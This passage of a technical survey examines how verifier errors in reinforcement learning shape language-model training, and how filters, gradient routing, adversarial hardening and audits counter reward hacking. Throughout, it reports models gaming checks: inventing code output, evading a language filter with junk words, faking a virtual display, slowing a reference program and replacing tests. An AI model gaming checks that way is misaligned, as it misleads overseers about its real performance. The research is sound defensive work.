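| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow J closely, and the policy still learned from a verifier that rejected 70% of correct answers. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy verifiers would eventually have caught up. With a KL penalty, they probably would not, because a smaller J leaves the final policy closer to the reference model.

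At J = 0.3, false acceptances lower performance by 1.4 points more than false rejections do. The paper's long-run formula does not explain this, since it predicts that wrong answers eventually disappear faster when all the errors are false acceptances. Dividing by the standard deviation may be the reason. In groups of eight, as in this experiment, with 12.8% of answers correct, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by about 0.75 if all the errors are false rejections and by 0.60 if they are all false acceptances. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The two gaps are equal when half the answers are correct, and above that the gap is larger with false acceptances.

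Random false rejections may therefore harm training more than false acceptances do when the policy already succeeds most of the time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment, by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on GSM8K, in which they did.

J also does not account for differences between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, only four points below its result without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4, which predicts only slow learning.

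### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that depend on the text by adding them to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the researchers could track the true reward throughout training.

They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Both models started with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with the perfect verifier. The researchers then planted one error at a time and tested each trained model on 500 new sums:

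| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
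| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Patterned false rejections caused only *delays*, in which the policy learned more slowly but headed for about the same final accuracy, because it could stop writing in the rejected format and then learn normally. Patterned false acceptances caused *plateaus*, in which the policy stopped improving too early, and *collapses*, in which it lost the ability it had. The same outcomes appeared in repeat runs with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

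"Delay" understates the effect in some of the OLMo runs. With half of its correct answers rejected at random, OLMo finished 13.5 points below the normal run, and lower than with half of its wrong answers accepted. This fits the calculation above, since a policy that reaches 80% or 90% accuracy spends much of its training in the range where random false rejections do more harm. A longer run might have closed the gap, but developers can't train indefinitely.

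The most extreme false rejections came from a verifier that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made langdetect, the program that identified the language, misclassify the text. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than they did with the formatting errors.

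Neither adaptation was related to arithmetic. Qwen stopped using a language that the developers might have wanted it to use, while OLMo learned to add junk to its answers, which is the kind of behaviour an input filter should prevent. A false rejection can therefore lead a policy to evade the filter even when it isn't reward hacking.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Both words guaranteed a full reward, but the answers containing them differed. The policy trained on "Certainly" put the word at the start of a mostly sound calculation. Once nearly every answer contained it, learning stopped because all the answers in a group earned the same reward. The policy trained on "python" wrote code for the sum, invented the output and reported it as the answer. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

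Egashira and colleagues capture the difference with a measure called *conditional advantage*. For a trigger t, let S_t be the set of outputs that contain it, and let A*(y) be the advantage that output y would get from a perfect verifier. Then

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs in S_t

In a group with two correct and two wrong answers, the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger's conditional advantage is +1 if it appears only in the two correct answers, 0 if it appears in one correct and one wrong answer, and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones. Rewarding a trigger with a positive conditional advantage also reinforces some useful behaviour, whereas rewarding one with a negative conditional advantage pushes the policy towards worse answers.

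The researchers tested this with about 60 three-token phrases, each as the trigger in a separate run. These four examples show how the outcome also depended on how common the phrase was before training:

| Trigger | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
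| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt over and over. "Let me verify" was about as unhelpful but less common, and the policy dropped it as it learned to answer correctly. The policy amplified even the rarer phrase that had a positive value, because it learned the phrase together with correct answers.

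A lower false acceptance rate did not always make training safer. A verifier that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer initially accepted fewer of them than one that accepted near misses on both sides. Yet the policy ended up worse, especially with OLMo, probably because the verifier rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates. But when "python" received its undeserved reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

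One variation resembles an input filter in front of a lenient judge. The verifier rejected all English text but accepted any other text containing "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese and so never wrote "Certainly", which protected it from that error, and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although the "Certainly" error alone had only made it plateau.

### How often a perfect verifier had to step in

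Egashira and colleagues also alternated between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten turned most plateaus into delays, but only slightly postponed the collapse caused by "python". Preventing that collapse took a perfect verifier in every second step.

The policy usually kept the trigger anyway. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and the policy learned nothing more from those steps. The remaining progress came from the steps with the perfect verifier. Occasional accurate checks can therefore save a policy's accuracy without removing the habit it learned from the faulty verifier.

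### How many good answers real verifiers reject

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured false rejections by Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program that compares mathematical answers with an answer key. Two language models rechecked 226,000 answers that the program had rejected, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. A manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all correct answers.

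The most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation, such as an answer that used words where the key used symbols, or an inequality where the key used an interval. Such mismatches affect other programs too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites reference answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection is an error. Gupta and Joshi report that the four configurations in that audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites, and that two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of them.

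Xu and colleagues found that Prime Verifier also made false rejections during training, wrongly rejecting about 20% of all outputs on average. Early in training, it marked no output as correct for 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. The policy could have learned from the other 15% of prompts, but every output in the group scored zero.

To recover these answers, the researchers trained a small model, TinyV, to review whatever Prime Verifier rejected. This added about 6% overhead to training. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one policy and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another.

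Much of this gain came from a benchmark the researchers built from hard-to-verify answers, where accuracy rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. The average gains on the other three benchmarks were only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The true benefit on those three may be larger, because Prime Verifier also graded them and could have rejected some correct answers from the policy trained with TinyV.

A reviewer like TinyV can also introduce false acceptances. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy learned to hack a fine-tuned model in the same position. Xu and colleagues do not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

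### Who and what loses reward

False rejections can be much more common for one group of outputs than the average suggests. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, gave three models the same 80 maths problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. They scored the answers both with a program that required an exact match to the answer key and with a more flexible check that recognised equivalent forms.

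The exact-match program rejected 64.2% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in Japanese, compared with 12.2% in English and 7.3% in Chinese. It rejected 307 of the 308 Japanese answers because the model had put angle brackets around the number, writing <18> instead of 18. The program rejected the other two models' correct answers most often in English, about 34% for each model, mainly because of formatting marks around the answer.

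A fixed test set had missed this. When Zhou and colleagues ran the program on prepared variants of correct and incorrect answers, its error rate was about 71% in every language. They had applied the same variants to all three languages, whereas the formatting of real answers varied by model and language. A filter could have the same problem if developers test it on examples they wrote themselves.

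The researchers warn that training with such a verifier would suppress correct Japanese reasoning, but their own short training run did not show this. Accuracy on the flexible check rose from 64.7% to 73.5% overall and from 75.0% to 87.5% in Japanese. However, the gap between the highest and lowest verifier error rates across languages rose from 41.7 to 50 points. With only 68 answers per model, this is weak evidence that the bias grew, but the run provides no evidence that better reasoning removes it.

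Rejection rates can also vary with problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a verifier without access to reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest. The experiment did not involve reinforcement learning, but the difference would matter there. If a policy solves a hard problem one time in eight, a group of eight outputs contains at least one correct answer about 66% of the time. If the verifier randomly rejects 49% of correct answers, only about 41% of groups contain a rewarded correct answer. The policy would lose more than a third of its opportunities to learn from that problem and almost none from the easy ones.

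All of these effects can go unnoticed if only final accuracy is measured. In the arithmetic experiments, Qwen learned to avoid displayed formulas when the verifier rejected them, but it still reached 85.2% accuracy, almost the same as normal. A benchmark that checks only the final number would not detect the lost notation, or a switch from English to Chinese. Input filters can cause the same kind of change, as in the earlier example where the honest style nearly disappeared after being wrongly rejected.

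### When false acceptances do little harm

False acceptances that follow a pattern are not always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests, and the same wrong program passes every time. An extended version with about 105 tests per task catches many of them.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks with either the original tests or the extended ones, using five random seeds and 400 steps. The policy trained with the original tests received 8.37 points more reward during training, but on new tasks the policy trained with the extended tests was only 0.20 points better. The 90% confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.42 to +0.74, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

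The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. An audit found that about half of these programs were wrong. The rest failed because the extended tests were at fault or for some other reason, such as a time limit. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training did not make them more common. There was also no increase in two other model families or in a longer run of 800 steps.

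One likely reason is that these errors had no shared trigger. "Certainly" earned a reward on every problem, whereas a bug that passes the tests for one MBPP task usually earns nothing on the next. The policy also had to write an almost correct program to pass. When correct and incorrect programs in a group both passed, they earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the incorrect ones.

The result comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Training improved them by less than three points on new MBPP tasks, which left little room for a large difference. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the extended tests. Zhang does not claim that the finding extends to stronger policies or longer runs, which might learn more from those groups.

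### Verifiers that are too lenient or too strict

Arunkumar and colleagues compared lenient and strict verifiers on a task with an exact measure of quality. In the task, a set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the requested tool. The policy being trained must explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. A program can compute exactly which features matter, so the true score falls if the explanation leaves out important features or adds irrelevant ones.

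The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps with this exact score or with a flawed version of it. The policy's true score before training was 0.731. The table gives the score after training, with two values where they ran two seeds:

| Score used in training | True score afterwards | Average error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 | None |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 | Too lenient |
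| Checks only for missing features | 0.692 | Too lenient |
| Misreads each feature's status 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 | Too strict |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.875 and 0.840 | Too strict |

Neither lenient score penalised irrelevant features, so the policy learned to cite more of them. One explanation listed eight features when only three mattered. The strict scores show that harshness alone is not harmful. The outdated rules scored the policy far too low but mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training depends on that ranking. Random misreading disrupted the ranking and did about as much damage as the lenient scores.

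To compare the two kinds of error, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each score ranked the worse of two explanations higher. They multiplied this by the share of training steps in which rewards differed within a group. When this product was equal, lenient scores did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. The researchers recommend leaning towards strictness when a developer has to choose.

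The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The 95% interval for the ratio ran from 1.7 to 7.3. With different software and hardware, lenient scores again did more harm, but the first lenient score in the table did less than half as much damage as in the original runs. The scores were also graded rather than accept-or-reject, so the ratio cannot be used to calculate how many false rejections do as much harm as one false acceptance.

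### Choosing a threshold

Gupta and Joshi note that researchers disagree about what a developer should optimise. Some recommend maximising J, and others precision (the share of rewarded answers that are correct). The two can favour different thresholds. In this invented example, the policy answers 10% of its problems correctly, and the error rates describe the filter and judge together:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
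|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 5% | 20% |
| False rejections | 40% | 10% |
| J | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 57% | 33% |

If the errors are random and stay at these rates, the lenient threshold has the better J and the policy should learn faster with it. But if the extra false acceptances include a fluent opener that works on every problem, the false acceptance rate will rise above 20%. In that case the strict threshold is the better choice, provided it blocks the opener.

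If the opener passes both thresholds, the stricter one makes matters worse. J reaches zero when the false acceptance rate equals one minus the false rejection rate, which is 60% for the strict threshold and 90% for the lenient one. So even if a stricter threshold lowers the overall error rate, it is worth its false rejections only if it removes errors that the policy could learn to trigger.

False rejections harm training least when they are spread evenly across outputs. A filter that gives a random 10% of outputs a score of zero, whether or not they are correct, multiplies J by 0.9, so the policy needs about 11% more steps. This may partly explain why Wong and colleagues' very sensitive probe reduced performance so little in the medical chat.

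A perplexity limit or keyword list rejects particular kinds of text, so its harm to training depends on which outputs it rejects. If it rejects every correct answer in one language or to one type of problem, and the policy finds no alternative that the filter accepts, the policy cannot learn from those prompts however long it trains. Zhou and colleagues suggest flagging a language for investigation if the verifier rejects more than 30% of its correct answers and the rejection rates of the best and worst languages differ by more than 20 percentage points. Developers could apply the same rule to a filter, with separate rates for each notation and level of difficulty, as long as they measure those rates on the current policy's outputs.

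## How can a filter be used without becoming the target?

A filter becomes a target when its verdict changes the reward. Developers can avoid this by using the verdict for something else, such as deciding which weights an output updates, which examples enter a later training set, or whether to stop a run. They can also fix the reward model or the test that the filter was protecting, so that there is less to catch. Sanitising an output before scoring it also gives the policy no reason to disguise a string, but this works only on strings that the sanitiser recognises.

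These options have different effects on the effective reward:

| Remedy | Effective reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Unchanged, so hacks still pay during training | The policy hacks throughout the run, and deleting the hacks can delete useful skills |
| Repairing the reward model, verifier or environment | Known hacks stop paying | Computation, and false rejections when a repair is too strict |
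| Filtering data for later fine-tuning | Unchanged within a run, but each round of filtering favours what the filter misses | Part of the data, and a new incentive if rounds repeat |
| Auditing a run from outside | Unchanged | The hacking has already begun when the audit finds it |

### Sending flagged updates to weights that developers later delete

Gradient routing uses a monitor's flag to choose which weights learn from an output. Before 2026, researchers had tried it in reinforcement learning only on a 273,000-parameter model in a five-by-five grid world. Ward and colleagues adapted it to language models with up to 8 billion parameters and called their version GRAFT.

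The developers freeze the original model and add two groups of neurons of equal size to every layer. The *retain adapter* is for behaviour they want to keep, and the *forget adapter* is for behaviour they plan to delete. Both are active while the policy generates its outputs, and each output earns its normal reward whether or not the monitor flags it. Unflagged outputs update both adapters, while flagged outputs update only the forget adapter, at twice the normal size.

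The doubling compensates for the retain adapter skipping these updates. Without the doubling, the policy as a whole would learn flagged behaviour more slowly than unflagged behaviour, so the monitor would again influence which behaviour the policy learns. The researchers also had to change the optimiser, Adam, because it rescales each weight's updates according to their usual size, which would have cancelled the doubling.

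In the banana example, "actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" both still get a reward of 1.1, so the policy gets no extra reward for switching to the word the monitor misses. The reward also gives the policy no information about which words the monitor flags.

After training, the developers delete the forget adapter and release the model with only the retain adapter. The steps so far don't directly train the model in that form, so the developers also train the retain adapter alone on a separate *anchor* task, ideally one that the model can't hack. In the Countdown experiment, the anchor task was a set of LeetCode programming problems.

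With both adapters active, the Countdown policy replaced the test in up to 38% of outputs. After the deletion, it hacked in 1.6% of outputs, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning and about 26% for the policy trained with a penalty. Ward and colleagues report a gain of about 16 percentage points over the starting model on a hack-proof version of the task, but the averages in one of their tables (79.2% and 60.2%) differ by 19 points.

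In a control run where every output updated both adapters, the final model was just as good at the task but hacked in about 22% of outputs, so the routing was responsible for the low hacking rate. In a second control, training only on the anchor task did not teach hacking, but it barely improved performance on Countdown.

GRAFT was not always the best choice. On two other programming benchmarks, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about as rarely as the starting model, but a model trained on the LeetCode anchor alone hacked just as rarely and solved more problems. A simpler method, *inoculation prompting*, also matched GRAFT in a variant where half of the Countdown prompts allowed no hacking. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that invites the bad behaviour during training and removes the instruction afterwards. It needs no monitor during training.

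### Why would deleting detected hacks remove the others?

GRAFT removes undetected hacks even though they still earn full reward and update the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons.

The policy may never reach the undetected hacks, because once it earns full reward by replacing the test, another hack adds little reward. In the Countdown runs, the other hacks never became common. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in some of the toy tasks the policy wrote undetectable hacks throughout training, yet the final model did not write them.

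The forget adapter may also make undetected hacks likely before the policy has practised them, so the retain adapter would have less to learn from each one. Or an undetected hack may mostly strengthen features that the forget adapter already contains. The evidence for either effect is limited. GRAFT did better than a forget adapter trained in advance and then frozen, which suggests that the first effect is not enough. In toy tasks, the measured updates to the two adapters did not show the strong difference that the second effect would predict.

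If the policy mainly stops exploring, the protection depends on the monitor catching an easy hack that earns a high reward. If the monitor caught only minor hacks, the policy could still increase its reward by finding better ones, and the retain adapter would learn those too.

GRAFT can also fail in the opposite direction, by removing useful skills. If the policy produces only hacks, as in the harder sorting task, the retain adapter has no honest solutions to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. In the toy tasks, leaving out the anchor reduced performance almost to zero in two of the six environments and below the starting model in a third. The anchor in these tasks was the same task with a penalty for flagged outputs, so the monitor still affected the reward in runs that used the anchor.

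The largest experiment used no reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which were hacks, and labelled only one hack in five. They then prompted the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated, whereas both the original model and one trained on perfectly cleaned data cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Without that prompt, most methods produced models that cheated on less than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained only one model per method.

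### Testing the verifier before the policy does

Repairing the scorer so that it no longer rewards a hack avoids the problem, because that hack then needs no filter. The same reasoning already informs the choice of scorer. Gupta and Joshi note that DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tasks because they are harder to hack, and consider the choice sound even though such rules often reject good answers.

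Rules have bugs too, and developers can look for them before training. *Fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs to find the ones it handles wrongly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed small verifiers for arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls and short Python functions. Ray wrote a deliberately flawed version and a strict version of each verifier, then ran both on the same generated outputs. The flawed versions accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong outputs, and the strict ones accepted none. Accepting none of them is weak evidence that a verifier is free of bugs the generator was not built to look for.

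The effect of each check is the more useful result. The flawed arithmetic verifier took the first number it found as the answer. Requiring a marked final answer cut false acceptances from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference on these cases, and then tightening the numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining false acceptances. A developer could therefore leave out the contradiction check and avoid the false rejections it might cause.

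Ray also tested existing software. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten contained the right value but did not give it as the final answer. A verifier built on the algebra library SymPy rejected those ten and accepted all 40 correct outputs. However, it could read only 76% of the outputs, while math-verify could read 90%, so it might reject more good answers from a policy that writes in other formats. The library jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them.

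A search program that picked from a fixed set of answer templates and saw only the reward fooled the flawed arithmetic and tool-call verifiers within four tries in every one of 100 trials. Ray did not train a language model, but a policy gets thousands of tries in even a short training run.

### Hardening an environment by attacking it

To use fuzzing, someone has to list the kinds of mistake in advance. For *agents*, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, that list would be very long. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and models found three unrelated ways to fake it: installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process, and replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected text.

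Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the search for such tricks. One language model, the hacker, tries to pass the tests without doing the task. A second, the fixer, patches the tests to block the trick. A third, the solver, attempts the task as intended, and the patch is accepted only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

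The hacker can read the tests' source code, so a weak model may find exploits that a stronger one would find without it. In KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics processors, the score is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. One hacker found a way to slow down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without the source code found this trick.

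On KernelBench, repairs made with the small model Gemini 3 Flash cut the success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to zero. On Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks, the rate fell only from 39% to 17%. KernelBench tasks share one testing program, so a fix found on one task protects the rest, but each Terminal Bench task can have its own weaknesses.

The repairs also caused a false rejection. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a single reference solution. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading code, and nobody noticed because the reference solution did not use it.

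Some of the same researchers improved the method a few months later. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved the tests to a separate computer environment that receives only the agent's finished files. They then ran the repair loop, with each patch having to pass a review, a replay of earlier honest solutions and a new honest attempt. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one making the repairs, did on 102 Terminal Bench tasks:

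| Attempts that passed | Original tests | Tests moved | Tests moved and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the tests' source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the tests stopped most of the published exploits with almost no downside, but it did little to stop an attacker who could read the source code. In one task, the agent's whole working folder still went to the new environment, so the agent could replace the real tests with its own. The loop fixed this by transferring only the file the agent was supposed to change.

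The extra validation also helped honest attempts pass, though after a single repair it let more attacks through. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 attacks and made one repair. Without validation, attacks with source access succeeded 72.5% of the time, and only 83.0% of honest attempts passed. With validation, 93.8% of honest attempts passed, but 83.3% of those attacks succeeded. Repeated repair let fewer attacks through than either version, and honest attempts passed only slightly less often than with the validated single repair.

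These figures are hard to translate into training risk. The 63% is too pessimistic because a policy normally cannot see the tests' source code. The attackers were also instructed to cheat, unlike a policy. But a policy makes far more attempts than the three per task in this evaluation, and once it finds a trick, training makes that trick common. Neither project trained a policy in the repaired environments.

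In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe one repair that researchers tested during training. In a logic task, the original verifier checked only the predicted labels, and policies learned to list labels instead of finding the rule behind them. A verifier that also tested the rule's structure kept the reward used in training close to the true reward. Only seven of the 58 studies in the survey tried a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

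### Training a policy to fool the reward model

Developers can't fix a learned reward model by editing a line of code, so they have to retrain it on examples it gets wrong. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found these examples by training a second policy, the adversary, solely to write bad responses that the reward model scores highly.

The method needs two reward models. R₁ is the one under attack and R₂ serves as a check. For a response y, the adversary earns

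R₁(y) − λ·R₂(y) if R₁(y) > T, and R₁(y) − C otherwise

T is the average score of ordinary responses to the same prompt, and λ is a weight set between 8 and 12. The constant C ensures that the second case is always worse than the first. The adversary therefore has to write a response that R₁ scores above average and R₂ scores as low as possible. The researchers keep the responses on which the two models disagree most, pair about 1,000 of them with better ordinary responses, and train a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset.

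The adversary found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks. A windowed perplexity filter would probably catch the gibberish but not a repeated prompt, because repeated text is highly predictable. Retraining can address all three weaknesses without a separate filter for each.

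After two rounds of retraining, the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before performance declined. Their peak performance was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was stability. The two rounds tripled the total computation, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 processors. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples resembled one another.

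Like any check that relies on a second opinion, this approach misses errors that both reward models share, because the adversary gets no reward for finding a bad response that both overrate. When the attack stops working, the reward model has become robust to this adversary but may still have other weaknesses.

### Does repeated repair ever finish?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for what developers gain by retraining the reward model several times during a run:

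R = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k)

R is the true reward, k is the number of rounds, and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Compared with a single round, k rounds add β·d·log k to R, so going from one round to four adds twice as much as going from four to eight. The number of rounds does not affect the errors captured by α, such as those from picking outputs that scored well partly by luck. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, and according to the paper, it will probably fail once k is large enough.

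In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. The gap between the trained reward and the true one shrank, with most of the gains in the first three rounds, but a small gap remained after the fourth with every setting they tried. Keeping the preference data from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest data. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the preferences came from a larger reward model instead of human raters, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different for a current model.

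The hardening loops reduced attacks on KernelBench to zero, while attacks on Terminal Bench kept falling but never reached zero. This difference fits the idea that repair can finish when the verifier is small and shared and the attacker stays the same. In both loops, "finished" means only that one particular hacker can't find any more attacks. A stronger policy or a new search for fooling strings could start the process again. Gupta and Joshi report that strings from a fresh search still fooled Li and colleagues' hardened judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

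Repair can be worthwhile without finishing, since a developer may need only enough protection for the length of the run.

### Filtering the data for a later round

Developers can also use a detector outside reinforcement learning, to clean the examples for a later round of fine-tuning. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, gradient fingerprints, designed for hacks that do not show in the text. In the paper's maths task, the correct answer appears in the prompt disguised as a problem number, and the policy learns to copy it while writing plausible reasoning.

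For each response, they calculate how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. This gradient is enormous, so they compute it only for small adapters on five layers and compress it into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint. A clustering algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A reviewer (in the experiments, a strong language model) reads the 16 most typical responses in each group and decides which group is hacking. The score for a new response is

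S = exp(−d_hack) / ( exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest) )

where d_hack and d_honest are the squared distances from its fingerprint to the centres of the two groups. A score near 1 means that the response looks like a hack. On code and logic problems, the method reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 80%, compared with about 60% for TRACE, which checks how early in its reasoning a model can already give the answer. A language model reading the reasoning managed about 40% on logic and 10% on code.

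To reduce hacking, the researchers stopped reinforcement learning before hacks took over, collected responses with correct answers, removed the suspicious ones and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. The table gives accuracy after each treatment. For maths and code, an answer counts toward accuracy only if it stays correct when the hint is wrong.

| | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continued | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
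| Policy at the stopping point | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned after filtering with fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Trained without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | not applicable |

The fingerprints helped on all three tasks, though they recovered well under half of the loss on maths and less than a quarter on code. Much of the benefit on maths came from stopping early. The filter also let some hacks through, since about 12% of the maths responses it kept failed the test with a wrong hint.

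These results come from one round of filtering. The policy could not adapt to the filter because the reward in the earlier training did not include the score. If developers repeat the cycle, each new policy learns from responses that passed the last filter, so training also selects for the filter's mistakes.

An invented example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that a policy makes honest attempts half the time, hacks openly 45% of the time and hacks in a disguised way 5% of the time. Hacks always produce the expected answer, while honest attempts succeed 30% of the time. The filter removes 90% of open hacks, 20% of disguised ones and 5% of correct honest answers. Each round uses new problems of the same difficulty, and the next policy reproduces the mixture of responses that survived:

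| | Honest attempts | Open hacks | Disguised hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| After one round | 63% | 20% | 18% |
| After two rounds | 53% | 6% | 41% |
| After three rounds | 31% | 1% | 68% |

The filter looks like a success after one round, but after three, hacking is more common than at the start and almost all of it is disguised. No output received a penalty, but responses survive at different rates, and repeated selection multiplies those differences just as a reward would. Honest attempts would improve with training, which would slow the effect, and recomputing the fingerprints for each new policy might expose some of the disguised hacks. The safest use is to filter a dataset once, as Ward and colleagues did with their recorded programming attempts, because a fixed dataset does not change in response to the filter.

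### Keeping one detector for audits

The remaining option is to keep a detector out of training and use it only to inspect the run. Developers already find hacks in finished models. Ward and colleagues cite six system cards as evidence that models hack their rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic published these reports with the models between 2024 and 2026. Inspecting the run during training could reveal such hacks sooner.

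Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an AI agent could detect reward hacking from training logs. They gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the judge's scores. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step where the biased score had diverged from the unbiased one and the exploit had become common among high-scoring outputs. This happened between steps 68 and 478.

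The auditing agent saw the prompts, outputs, grading criteria and total scores, but not the bias or the separate bonus. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what had changed, measured how often the suspected trick occurred, and narrowed down when it began. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began differed from the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Two monitors that read outputs one step at a time each missed three of the six runs, and seeing the scores did not help them. An auditor can see the change clearly by comparing a response full of self-praise with what the policy wrote 200 steps earlier, though the response may look harmless on its own.

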